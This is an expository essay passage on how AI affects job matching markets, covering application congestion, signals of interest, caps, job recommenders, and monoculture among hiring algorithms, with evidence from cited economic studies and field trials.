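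Recommenders also commonly learn about one user from similar users. This undermines the theorem itself, which assumes that everyone else's lists stay fixed. Suppose the system treats Ana and Ben as similar. Ana tells its chat assistant that she wants the clinic job most, but she clicks on every depot vacancy she sees. If her clicks lead the system to put the depot first on Ben's list, Ben goes to the depot and Ana gets the clinic job, which she could not have got by changing only her own list.

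A platform could prevent much of this by using clicks only to draft a ranking, then submitting the version that the user approves. It would also have to stop her clicks from affecting anyone else's list. She couldn't check 2,000 entries, but carefully checking the top of the list might catch most of the mistakes that matter, because under deferred acceptance the order of the jobs below the one she gets makes no difference to her. When Rusak and colleagues used their participants' lists to simulate people taking turns to choose tasks, over 90% got one of their top 15 out of 50. In a more competitive market, she would have to read further down.

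### Employers' preferences have to come from somewhere too

In the MBA course, a language model scored the students on the companies' behalf, using profiles of both. The deferred acceptance algorithm then used those scores to assign each team to a company for the semester. Having a model do the scoring saves employers time, but wrong guesses can lead to bad matches, as they did at the library.

Employers may not know their own preferences until they have met some applicants. *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Interviews* (Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a market that repeats many times, in which both sides learn from interviews. In one example, two workers want the same firm, which hires the wrong one because it has misjudged them. The firm later realises its mistake, but the worker it rejected can't see this and never reapplies. If the firm leaves the post empty for a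 round, the others can see the vacancy and the market corrects itself. Software that always fills a post with the candidate it currently ranks highest would miss this chance to correct the mistake. In the main versions of the model, two interviews per worker in each round are enough to keep workers' total losses below a fixed limit, however long the market runs.

More accurate software can't fix unlawful bias. If managers used to reject older applicants because of their age, a model trained on their decisions may learn this as a preference, and the better it learns, the more closely it will reproduce their discrimination. A stable matching can still be discriminatory, because an applicant whom an employer rejects out of prejudice can't form a blocking pair with that employer.

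Applicants can also lose out even when no one is prejudiced against them. Liang extends the clone model to two groups that are identical except that the platform has better data on one group. On a very large platform, the searcher's match is more likely to come from the group with better data, and the probability approaches certainty as the number of traits grows. In hiring, the platform might have less data on people who have just arrived in the country, spent years caring for a relative, or kept their lives off the internet.

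## What happens when AI makes applying almost free?

Even if AI learned exactly what workers and employers wanted, they could still run out of time to arrange matches. American clinical psychologists had this problem in the early 1990s, when offers were made by telephone. The rules required about 500 sites to fill just over 2,000 training posts in one day each year. From 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. on the second Monday in February, employers phoned candidates they had already interviewed. A candidate could hold her best offer until 4 p.m. but had to turn down the rest.

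This was deferred acceptance by telephone, with employers making the offers. In *Turnaround Time and Bottlenecks in Market Clearing*, Roth and Xing (1997) proved that with unlimited time the calls would lead to the same stable match as a computer running the algorithm. They simulated a market of 200 candidates and 50 employers with four posts each, in which an offer took five minutes and a rejection one minute. On average the calling went on for more than 18 hours, although 90% of the candidates had an offer after about an hour.

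The last few posts caused the delay. At nine o'clock, 50 employers can phone at once, but an employer with four offers out has to wait for a rejection before it calls anyone else. Late in the day, one candidate gets a better offer and rejects her old one. The employer she rejected then phones the next person on its list while everyone else waits. After eight hours, an average of 137 offers were still to come, at a rate of 10 to 12 an hour. Extra telephones would have made little difference by then, because employers were waiting for one another.

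When Roth and Xing closed the simulated market at four o'clock, about 8% of candidates and 4% of employers could still form blocking pairs. Those figures rose to 40% and 25% if candidates with two similar offers waited until the deadline to choose between them.

Real employers knew that a late rejection could leave them with an empty post. Roth and Xing spent the selection day of 1993 with a programme with five posts and a ranked list of 20 candidates. Its directors' policy was "don't tie up offers with people who will hold them all day". They first phoned numbers 1 and 2, along with numbers 3, 5 and 12, who had promised to accept at once. When numbers 1 and 2 went elsewhere, the directors skipped number 4 and phoned 8 and 10, who had also said they would accept. The programme filled its posts in 21 minutes, with candidates 3, 5, 8, 10 and 12.

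The psychologists switched to a computerised central match for jobs starting in 1999, and a computer can process a few hundred offers almost instantly. AI agents could process offers as quickly without a clearinghouse, but only if people let them accept and reject offers unsupervised. If a person needed a day to think about each offer, the 137 left after the eighth hour would take four and a half months. Faster offers also don't help an employer that has to read a thousand applications before it can make an offer.

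### More applications, no more attention

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work, and 100 employers each have one job and time to read 50 applications.

| | Everyone sends 5 | Everyone sends 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per employer | 50 | 1,000 |
| Share that employers read | 100% | 5% |
| Applications read per job-seeker | 5 | 5 |

The extra 95 applications don't help the average job-seeker, and they give employers a worse selection to read. If people apply only to their five favourite jobs, and those choices are spread evenly across employers, every application an employer reads comes from someone keen on the job. But an employer that picks 50 applications at random when everyone applies everywhere will find only two or three from people who rank the job in their top five.

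Nobody can solve this alone. If everybody else sends five applications, a job-seeker who sends 100 can expect employers to read about 98 of them. If everybody else sends 100, a job-seeker who sends five has less than a one-in-four chance that an employer will read any of them. The hospitals that hired students two years early had the same problem.

The example fixes how much employers read, but *Managing Congestion in Matching Markets* (Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria, 2021) lets employers decide. Employers pay a cost to screen each applicant and can't tell whether the applicant has already taken another job. Applicants pay a cost for each application and accept the first offer they get. If each application has a probability p of producing an offer, an applicant who sends m applications finds a job with probability 1 − e^(−mp). At a 2% chance per application, 50 applications give her a 63% chance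 of a job and 100 give her 86%. She keeps applying until another application would cost more than it adds, ignoring how her applications lower everyone else's chances.

Who suffers depends on whether workers or jobs are scarce. If there are enough jobs for nearly everyone and applying is easy, employers waste effort screening people who have already taken other jobs. For the typical employer, this effort cancels the whole benefit of hiring, and some stop looking. If jobs are scarce, the applicants waste their effort. With 1.4 applicants per job, they keep at most half of what the jobs are worth to them after subtracting the effort of applying. With 1.9 they keep at most a third, and with ten, as in the example above, the same formula gives about 5%.

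Making applications easier doesn't raise these limits, because people respond by sending more. When applying already takes little effort and jobs are scarce, the model implies that halving the effort per application roughly doubles the number sent. A worker whose agent made applying effortless would escape this waste, but someone would still have to deal with the applications.

Arnosti and colleagues also cite evidence that users of real platforms waste effort on people who are unavailable. On Airbnb, only 15% of inquiries ended in a booking, and an initial rejection halved a guest's chance of booking anything. On the freelance site oDesk, employers often invited workers who turned out to be too busy, and employers whose invitations were declined were much less likely to hire anyone.

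### How fast the pile is growing

The most detailed figures come from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers submit a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used the site's records of about 61,000 coding jobs. The average job attracted 28.9 applications in the two years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and 62.7 in the 20 months after it. They estimate from clicks and rankings that employers seriously considered about 12 applications per job before the release and 17 after it.

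AI may not have caused all of this growth. Applications per worker rose only from 10.4 to 12.8. Most of the increase in applications per job came from more workers, about 134,000 instead of 92,000, competing for fewer jobs. AI may have encouraged newcomers to apply, but a slump in other coding work could have done so too. The site's own AI tool wrote 14% of the later proposals, and nobody knows how many workers used ChatGPT directly.

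Figures for ordinary hiring are less detailed. Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a blog post from a firm that sells résumé checks, relays an October 2026 report by the software company Workday. The median filled job drew 69 applicants, up from 58 a year earlier, and 84% of job-seekers said they had used AI in their search. The 30% rise in Burleigh's (2026) *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* is relative to the years before the pandemic, while LinkedIn itself reported a 45% rise in a single year in 2025. These two figures probably measure different things, since total applications also rise when more people look for work.

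It is also unclear whether hiring has slowed. Workday's figure for the time to fill a job stayed at around 60 days, but Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, reported that hiring was taking longer. A rise from 58 to 69 applicants is about 19%, which adds to recruiters' work but is far smaller than the twentyfold increase in the example.

*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay on the personal blog Strange Loop Canon, simulates what might happen if every customer looking for a contractor had an AI agent. Each customer's agent can message many contractors, whose own agents need computing power to reply. When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, the response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and the net benefit to participants dropped by 88%. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss.

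These numbers depend on the rules of one simulation and are not a forecast for the job market. Five times as many requests would have cut the response rate only to about 10% if contractors had answered as many messages as before, so the simulated contractors must have replied to fewer people in total. A real employer with a full inbox would more likely keep reading at its usual pace and ignore the rest. Prices are also harder to use in hiring, because employers care about more than which applicant will pay the most to be considered.

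### What a cover letter used to show

Employers learn less from an application that took little effort, even if somebody reads it. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an otherwise useless activity can reveal ability if it is easier for able people than for others. In the same way, a tailored cover letter may contain nothing important, but it shows that the applicant read the advertisement and thought the job worth some trouble.

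Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how closely each proposal engaged with the job, and counted near-copies of a worker's other proposals as not tailored at all. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better on this score raised a worker's chance of being hired by as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids averaged $149. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored ones, and those who made more effort were more likely to finish the job successfully if hired. The effort involved was only about a minute and a half on average.

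In applications from March 2024 on, the same improvement was worth only about $15, and a tailored proposal no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, the ones that took the least time were the most tailored.

To estimate the effect on who gets work, Galdin and Silbert modelled the pre-ChatGPT market and then removed the written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because they hired weaker workers but paid them less. The simulation removes the signal completely, whereas some of its value appears to have survived, given the $15 figure. The effect also depends on able workers charging more, which puts them at a disadvantage when employers can judge little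 except price.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of Freelancer.com's AI tool in April 2023. In eight months of data covering more than 5 million cover letters, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The drop appeared within a month and also affected letters written without the tool, so workers who still wrote their own got less credit for tailoring them. Employers paid more attention to reputation scores instead, which favours people who already have a record on the site. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages, but warn that the long-term effects may differ. The study supports the view that AI makes cover letters a weaker signal, but it covers the same site as Galdin and Silbert's, where strangers from all over the world compete for small jobs.

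In two field experiments, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mainly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more. Experiments reported by Columbia Business School found that generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less skilled ones.

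Help with writing doesn't always make applications less informative. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly half a million job-seekers, some of whom got software that improved their writing but did not generate text. Employers hired these people 8% more often, at 10% higher wages, and were no less satisfied with them afterwards. Correcting a résumé can make a person's experience easier to see, whereas a generated letter can suggest interest the applicant doesn't have. However, some of the gain may have come at the expense of applicants without the software, so it might be smaller if everybody had it.

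Employers can send false signals too. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, offered some employers on an online labour market a first draft of their job advertisement written by GPT-3.5. Those employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job. But the AI-written posts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire, so the number of matches didn't rise.

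MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* explains that an AI tool for writing posts attracted employers who only wanted to see who was available. It also made posts more generic. Applicants could no longer treat a long, detailed post as evidence of a serious employer, because every post was now long. Wiles and Horton estimate that the time job-seekers wasted was worth six times what employers saved. An AI agent that applied to every suitable vacancy would send many of its applications to employers who weren't serious about hiring.

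### The queue moves to the interviews

A central match relieves congestion only at the stage it covers. In the American doctors' match, the applications and interviews that come first are still uncoordinated and congested. Hospitals have to choose whom to interview from many applications, and some use AI to sort them, which has caused new problems such as misread transcripts.

Cheaper interviews can make this worse. When the pandemic moved residency interviews online in the 2020–21 season, students no longer had to pay for flights and hotels, but hospitals still had to find staff for every interview. The economists Vikram Manjunath and Thayer Morrill studied what they call interview hoarding, where students accept more interviews but hospitals offer no more than before. They proved that if the original interviews would have led to a stable match, none of the students who would have found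 a place end up better off, and some may end up worse off.

Suppose hospitals hold 12 interviews for each of 40,000 posts, or 480,000 in all. If 50,000 applicants shared them equally, each would get nine or ten. If the strongest 10,000 accept 25 each, the other 40,000 are left with an average of fewer than six. But the strongest 10,000 can fill only 10,000 posts. Some hospitals will have given most of their interviews to people who go elsewhere, and may end up with empty posts while applicants they never met go without work. Deferred acceptance can't fix this, because neither side will rank somebody it hasn't met.

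An AI clearinghouse that handled only final offers would have the same weakness, because it would produce a stable match only among people who had already got through the crowded part of the process.

### Scarce signals of interest

One remedy is to let people apply widely but give each of them only a few signals of strong interest. The candidates who told the psychology programme that it was their first choice were sending such a signal. It was fairly credible because a candidate who broke her word would have to do so on the telephone, in a small profession where others could hear of it. An AI agent could send the same message to a hundred employers, none of whom would learn about the others. Signals therefore work only if a platform counts them and can stop people from opening several accounts.

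New economists have had a system of this kind since 2006, when the American Economic Association began letting each job-seeker signal interest to up to two employers. Peter Coles and colleagues estimated in 2010 that a signal raised the chance of an interview by about seven percentage points. Signals help most with employers that might otherwise assume the candidate isn't interested, such as a small college far from where she lives. A famous department learns little from a signal, since it already expects most people to want the job.

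Residency programmes have gone further. In 2020–21, otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine) gave each applicant five signals. Steven Pletcher and colleagues found that applicants got interviews at about 58% of the programmes they signalled and 14% of the others. That comparison exaggerates the effect of signalling, because applicants signal programmes where they already have a good chance. The researchers therefore also asked applicants where they would have sent a sixth signal, and the interview rate at those programmes was about 23%. Much of the remaining 35-percentage-point gap was probably due to the signal, though the sixth choice may have been a slightly worse fit than the first five.

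In the example of 1,000 job-seekers, three signals each would make 3,000 in all. If people spread them evenly, each employer would get 30 and could read every one, with time for 20 other applications. If ten popular employers attracted half of the signals, each of the ten would get 150 and could read only a third of them, while the other 90 would get about 17 each and read them all. A job-seeker who signals only popular employers could easily waste all three. People with well-informed advisers will make this mistake less often. A recommender that spread applicants across vacancies might help those without them.

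Theory also gives reasons for caution. Arnosti and colleagues cite models in which signals lead to more matches, because employers make offers to people who will accept, but also a model by Alexey Kushnir in which signals lead to fewer. In Kushnir's model, employers already have a good idea of what most workers want, and signals from workers with unusual tastes disrupt the coordination this allows. The number of signals also matters. Orthopaedic surgery gave each applicant 30 in 2022–23. With that many, a programme may reasonably conclude that anyone who didn't send it a signal isn't interested, and the signals then work much like a cap on applications.

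### Caps and fees

A cap limits how many applications each person can send. In the example, a cap of five would let employers read every application. In the model of Arnosti and colleagues, a well-chosen cap makes both sides better off when employers get too many applications from people who have already found work. When jobs are scarce, it can spare applicants most of their wasted effort, though it sometimes leaves employers slightly worse off. In the cases they calculated, a single cap could always give each side at least three-quarters of what it would get from its own best cap.

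The right cap is hard to find in practice because it depends on how many jobs and applicants there are. When Arnosti and colleagues let applicants vary in skill, a cap sometimes restrained mainly the weaker ones, which helped the stronger, and sometimes did the reverse. Someone whom few employers would hire, perhaps because she is changing careers or has gaps in her record, needs to apply more widely. A cap on one job board may also just send people to another.

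Freelancer.com already caps the number of bids a member can make each month, but it sells higher limits. In the period that Cui and colleagues studied, free members could make 6 bids a month, members paying $4.99 could make 50, and those paying $8.95 could make 100. Only members paying $8.95 or more could use the AI writing tool, so those best equipped to produce applications in bulk could also send the most. Applications per job more than doubled under a paid system like this, so a cap that members can cheaply raise may do little to prevent a flood of applications.

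An open fee discourages people from applying for jobs they are unlikely to get or don't much want. Magnac and He studied a real matching market that used versions of deferred acceptance with different application costs, and found that a low cost reduced congestion without harming the quality of the matches. Arnosti and colleagues proved that a fee can achieve exactly what a cap does for employers, but it is worse for applicants. In their model, raising the cost of applying never helps applicants, because the gain from weaker competition never exceeds what they pay. The result could change if the platform returned the money to applicants, or if applying required work that gave employers useful information.

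How much applicants spend on fees depends on their wealth as well as their interest. In the 2024–25 season, the main application service for American residencies charged $11 for each of the first 30 programmes in a specialty and $30 for each one after that, so applying to 80 programmes would have cost $1,830. A well-off student can treat that as insurance, while a poorer one who wants the job just as much may have to stop at 30. Fees are even harder on unemployed people, who need to send the most applications when they have the least money. Giving every applicant the same number of free signals avoids this problem, though it still favours people who know where to send them.

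Employers could pay instead. Emma Wiles suggests charging them ten cents or a dollar to use an AI tool for writing job posts, to discourage those who don't really intend to hire. The charge would hardly affect serious employers, and job-seekers would waste less time, but it might not deter a company that makes money by collecting applications.

### Closing the vacancy

A platform can also limit how many applications each vacancy accepts. John Horton and Shoshana Vasserman tested a mild version on an online labour market, where some vacancies stopped taking applications after a certain number unless the employer clicked a button to reopen them. These vacancies received 11% fewer applications, but the employers were no less likely to hire and no less satisfied. This makes a cap one of the better-supported remedies, although an 11% cut is small next to the growth on Freelancer.com.

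A limit of this kind rewards speed, which favours applicants who use AI agents. If each employer in the example took only the first 50 applications, agents that watched for new vacancies could fill the quota within seconds. A person who looks for work in the evening, after a shift or once the children are asleep, would find every vacancy closed. A platform could instead collect applications for a week and draw 50 at random, but a well-qualified applicant might lose the draw. People would also again have a reason to enter as many draws as possible, so the lottery would need a cap on entries as well.

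### What AI screening can't restore

Employers can use software to read every application they receive. In the example, a screening model could read all 1,000 applications to each employer in minutes, but there would still be only 100 jobs. If the employers liked the same people, they would make offers to the same few candidates, who could each accept only one. The employers would then work down their lists one rejection at a time, as the psychologists did. In the model of Arnosti and colleagues, easier screening also helps employers more than applicants. It spares employers the effort of checking people who turn out to be unavailable, but where jobs are scarce, applicants still waste most of their effort competing with one another.

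Screening software cannot recover information that an application no longer contains. Suppose one worker studies an advertisement for ten minutes and another lets an AI agent apply to 200 jobs overnight. If their letters are equally well tailored, neither a manager who skims them nor a model that processes every word can tell from the letters which worker is more interested. The model may even do harm by treating the tailoring as evidence of interest, as employers did before 2022.

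The screening model can use other information, such as work history, but this also has limits. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers could see on Freelancer.com, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. Relying on past work also shuts out newcomers, and 84% of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release had never won a job on the site. Many of them may have been unsuitable, but the cover letter had been one of the few ways for a good newcomer to stand out.

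Employers could add a step that takes effort, such as an automated interview. If each interview took six minutes, like LinkedIn's prescreening, a person who applied for 100 jobs would spend ten hours on them. This would be fairer to poor people than an application fee, but harder on people with long shifts or children to look after. Automated interviews also require almost nothing from employers, who therefore have little reason to limit how many people they ask. The interviews would stop being a sign of effort once personal agents could answer the questions. A supervised test or a paid trial day is harder to hand over to an agent, but it takes up the employer's time, so the employer can offer it to only a few out of a thousand applicants.

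## What happens when many people rely on the same model?

Caps and signals are designed for people who decide for themselves where to apply. If one recommender decides for everybody, too many people can apply for the same vacancy even when each sends only one application. In the opening example, a recommender that showed each worker only the job they liked best would send Ana and Ben to the clinic and Cleo to the library. The clinic would hire Ben, Ana would be out of work, and the depot would have no applicants.

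Showing each vacancy to only one person would give everyone a job, for instance by sending Ben to the depot. But Ben and the clinic would still prefer each other, so spreading people across vacancies means hiding good options from some of them.

### Fifty-nine million recommendations in Sweden

The largest test of a job recommender took place on Platsbanken, a job board that is run by Sweden's public employment service and lists almost every vacancy in the country. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot built a recommender that learned only from clicks (*How can AI improve search and matching?*, 2023). If two people had opened many of the same advertisements, it suggested to each what the other had viewed. Between April 2021 and March 2022, it paired registered job-seekers with vacancies 59 million times.

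The researchers randomised both sides of the market, which included 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. Half of the users saw a list of up to ten suggestions, and only half of the vacancies could appear on it. Users who saw the list clicked on the suggested vacancies 44% more and applied to them 31% more. They applied less elsewhere, so their total number of applications didn't detectably rise. Among users registered with the employment service, the share who found work rose by 0.4 percentage points from 60.5%, a relative gain of about 0.7%. An undated abstract of the same study, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, gives 0.6%. Under both estimates, the list had a small effect at low cost, with about four more people per thousand finding a job.

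Randomising the vacancies let the researchers measure crowding. Users who saw no suggestions applied equally often to promoted and unpromoted vacancies, but their chance of getting a promoted job was 1.5% lower because the recommender had sent extra rivals to those vacancies. For users who saw suggestions, the recommendations raised employment in the jobs the system had picked for them by about 2%, and crowding reduced that gain by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

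Several things probably kept crowding so mild. The researchers had removed the most popular vacancies, about 15% of the total, from the suggestions, and different users got different lists. Most importantly, the recommender changed people's behaviour only a little. A promoted vacancy received about 2% more applications. Since a typical vacancy drew 5.4 a week, that is roughly one extra application every nine weeks, and most advertisements closed after about a month.

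### Would it still work if everyone followed the advice?

If every Platsbanken user had seen the list and responded in the same way, the increase in applications might have doubled to 4%, still less than one extra application per vacancy over a month. Showing the list to everybody would probably have done little harm. But the suggested vacancies attracted less than 5% of users' clicks even when the list was on display. The Swedish figures are therefore a poor guide to the effects of an AI agent that applied to whatever its model ranked highest, because it would control all of its user's applications.

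A Danish trial comes closer to testing full adoption. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) covers about 92,000 people on unemployment benefit, who had to log in to the public employment service's website every week. Some saw how many vacancies there were in the occupations they had chosen, some got suggestions for other occupations, and some got both. The researchers also gave advice to a larger share of people in some regions than in others.

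Advice raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% over the following year where fewer than half of job-seekers got it, but the gain disappeared where more than three-quarters did. Recipients crowded one another out, while job-seekers without advice did no worse and may have benefited as rivals moved elsewhere. The advice drew on a list of the five most common moves out of each occupation, so people with the same background tended to get the same suggestions.

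Le Barbanchon and colleagues think they found so little crowding because their suggestions were more personal. That may be part of the reason, but the Danish advice also had a much larger effect on the people who received it, so there was more benefit to lose to competition from others. A small pilot of a powerful recommender could easily look successful and then fail when the platform offered it to everyone.

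### Spreading people across vacancies

A recommender can take crowding into account from the start. In *ReCon* (2023), Mashayekhi and Lijffijt added a penalty to an ordinary job recommender for showing some vacancies to far more people than others. On two real job-market datasets, this spread the suggestions more evenly across vacancies while keeping them a good fit. The test used existing data, so it couldn't show whether more people would find work.

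France's public employment service tried the idea on real job-seekers. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, built a model that predicted how many people each firm would hire, how much a worker would lose by changing occupation, and how quickly extra applications to a firm would stop producing extra hires. They then calculated how likely each person should be to see each firm to maximise total employment, and drew recommendations at random with those probabilities. Two people with identical profiles could therefore be recommended different firms.

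About 500,000 people received these recommendations by email, and another 300,000 formed a comparison group. The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by 1%. An application to a recommended firm was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one to an average firm on the service's platform, so the model was good at finding employers who would hire. But only about 7% of people applied to the firms they were sent, and the researchers estimate that about 6% would have done so without the email. With so few extra applications, they couldn't measure crowding precisely, though applications seemed less likely to succeed as a firm received more of them.

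New York's school match shows what can go wrong without such precautions. The city tells pupils which programmes they have at least a 99% chance of getting into. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated recommending to every pupil all the good nearby programmes where they had that chance, in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*. If enough pupils took the advice, programmes had to turn many of them away, and their chances fell below 99%. Pupils with few good schools nearby suffered most, because they were all recommended the same ones.

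To address this, the researchers capped the number of pupils who could receive a recommendation for each programme. They set the caps by rerunning an earlier year's match in simulations with different numbers of pupils following the advice. In a trial in the 2025–26 admissions round, 16.4% of the 444 pupils who got recommendations listed at least one of the recommended programmes. Among 822 similar pupils who got none, 10.5% listed a programme the system would have recommended. In the first group, 5.6% ended up at one of these programmes, compared with 3.3% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. No recommended programme rejected any of the 444, but so few pupils were unlikely to overcrowd a city's schools even without a cap, so the evidence for the cap comes mainly from the simulated reruns.

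A job board would find such caps harder to set. New York has everybody's preference lists and knows how many places each school has, so it can rerun the match on a computer. A job board rarely knows how many of its users an employer will interview, or who is applying through other sites.

The platform could instead tell people how crowded each vacancy is and leave the choice to them. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search* reports field experiments on an online job platform in which pointing out vacancies with few or no applicants raised applications to them by 0.9% to 6.4%. The effect is modest, but Ben would still see the clinic's vacancy. If the platform quietly steered him to the depot, it would be deciding that other people's chances mattered more than his first choice.

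### Ten employers, one model

Employers can also converge on the same applicants if they all judge applicants in the same way. Monoculture means that many employers use the same or closely related screening models. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin every field if all the farmers grow the same crop. In hiring, a few vendors serve a large share of big employers. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), more than 60% of the hundred largest American companies were using algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, by May 2023.

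Suppose ten employers each use a model's scores to reject half of their applicants, and the scores are random. If each employer uses its own model and the errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject the same person is one half to the tenth power, or about 0.1%. If they share one model, the probability is 50%, because anyone rejected by one employer is rejected by all ten.

This comparison, which makes monoculture look five hundred times worse, ignores the number of jobs. Suppose 1,000 people apply and each of the ten employers has 50 posts. Only 500 people can be hired, whatever software the employers use. With separate models, the employers can't each pass half of all applicants, because each would then have 500 successful candidates for 50 posts. They would have to raise their cutoffs, the lowest scores they accept.

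| | Ten separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants above each employer's cutoff | 6.7% | 50% |
| People hired | 500 | 500 |
| People hired by their first choice | 67 | 500 |

With separate models, each employer makes offers to its own top 6.7% of applicants. Each applicant then has a one-half chance of missing the cutoff at all ten employers, so 500 people find work and 500 don't. With the shared model, the 500 people above the cutoff get offers from every employer and choose their favourite. The table assumes that first choices are spread evenly across the employers.

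Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, make this argument for stable matches in general. As long as employers would rather fill a post than leave it empty, monoculture changes which people go without a job but not how many. If employers instead left posts empty when no applicant met a fixed standard, a shared model could also reduce hiring.

### Who gains and who loses

When scores contain some information about ability, as real scores do, separate models have an advantage for employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, began the formal study of the subject. They found that two employers can hire weaker recruits by sharing an algorithm than by judging applicants separately, even when the algorithm is more accurate than either employer's own judgement.

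Peng and Garg show that the advantage of separate scoring grows with the number of employers. In their model everyone agrees on what makes a good worker, but each score includes a random error. When employers score separately, an applicant finds work if her best score is above the cutoff. If ability runs from 0 to 1 and a score can be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction, a single error typically varies by about 0.29. With ten separate scores, nearly everyone gets a lucky one, and the error in a person's best score varies by only about 0.08. Luck then differs little between applicants, so the most able people get the jobs. With a shared model, an able person who gets an unlucky score has no second chance, however many employers there are.

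This result holds only if very large errors are rare enough, since otherwise one extreme overestimate could still get a weak applicant hired. It also depends on employers wanting the same people. Peng and Garg suggest that monoculture might do more harm where employers want different things, because a common score would give little weight to a strength that only one employer values.

The same model gives more mixed results for applicants. Under monoculture, every applicant who is matched gets their first choice, so the average applicant does better than with separate models. But an able applicant is more likely to end up without a job. Someone with savings might be more willing to accept that risk for a better chance of her favourite job than someone who has to pay rent next week.

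Monoculture also removes the reward for applying widely. When employers use separate models, each extra application is another chance of a lucky score, which favours people who can send hundreds. In Peng and Garg's setting, a person facing a shared model does just as well by applying only to her favourite employer. This would reduce the number of applications if applicants knew employers shared a model and believed extra applications were useless.

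Some recent work treats the danger as limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of total welfare in one model of hiring with shared advice, and finds no sign of a grave risk. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. They take the loss of information more seriously but don't think it is decisive. Raghavan also co-wrote the paper that started the debate.

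These arguments are persuasive about totals, but less so about people who have to look for work repeatedly. Suppose the 1,000 applicants need seasonal jobs and approach ten new employers every year. If the employers have separate models that make new errors each year, about 3% of applicants will miss out five years in a row. If all the employers use the same model and it has the same data each year, the same 500 people, half of the applicants, will miss out every time. The number of jobs is the same in both cases.

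### What audits have found

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. The data cover 2018 to 2022 and include about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. The vendor used 555 models for 1,746 positions, so some positions shared a model. It also reused each person's game results for 330 days, so different models often scored the same performance.

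Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got no recommendation, also more than expected by chance. A person without a recommendation was unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

When the researchers had 495 of the models score a random sample of 939 applicants, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But people apply to related jobs, and the models for those jobs tended to agree. A person applying within a realistic range of positions would have needed 25 applications to reduce the risk that all would be rejected to below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

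These figures show that the models agreed, but not that they were wrong, because the study didn't measure how well anyone did the job. Some applicants may have suited few of the positions. The researchers point out that rejections looked independent in an earlier study, which sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. But its designers made the applications about equally attractive, so even employers with identical standards would have had little reason to favour the same ones.

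The data also show how averages can hide discrimination. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.9, and American regulators usually look more closely when it is below 0.8. But in about 11% of individual positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a margin too large to put down to chance. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

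Language models may bring monoculture even to employers who choose different vendors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, and simulated firms that used them to rank applicants. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona looked at where this agreement comes from. They gave ten open models from different companies a vacancy and two short career profiles, and asked which person to call for an interview. They then changed the name and graduation date on one profile to suggest a different race, sex or age.

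Bone and colleagues tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a system for predicting text into a useful assistant. They counted a profile as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred its rival. Post-training raised the share of excluded profiles from 5.6% to 17.3%. If the models had chosen at random, the share would have been about 1%.

The rise is less alarming than it looks, because one profile in each pair has to lose. If all ten models had always picked the better candidate, half of the profiles would still have counted as excluded. The post-trained models' choices also depended more on how well people's skills and experience fitted the vacancy, which probably explains most of their agreement.

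The difference by age is more troubling, because the profiles were otherwise the same. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of profiles whose graduation dates implied an age of 45 or more, and 14.5% of those that implied 35 or less. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older people during post-training. Individual employers may be just as prejudiced, but an older worker rejected by one can hope that the next will be different. All ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, so larger commercial systems might behave differently.

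A screening model might also rank a résumé higher if it wrote that résumé itself. Applicants would then gain by guessing which model an employer used, and people who wrote their own résumés could be at a disadvantage with every employer. Neither audit can show whether this happens, because pymetrics scored games and the profiles in the other study contained almost no prose. A direct test would have several models rewrite the same résumé without changing the facts, then compare how each model ranked the versions.

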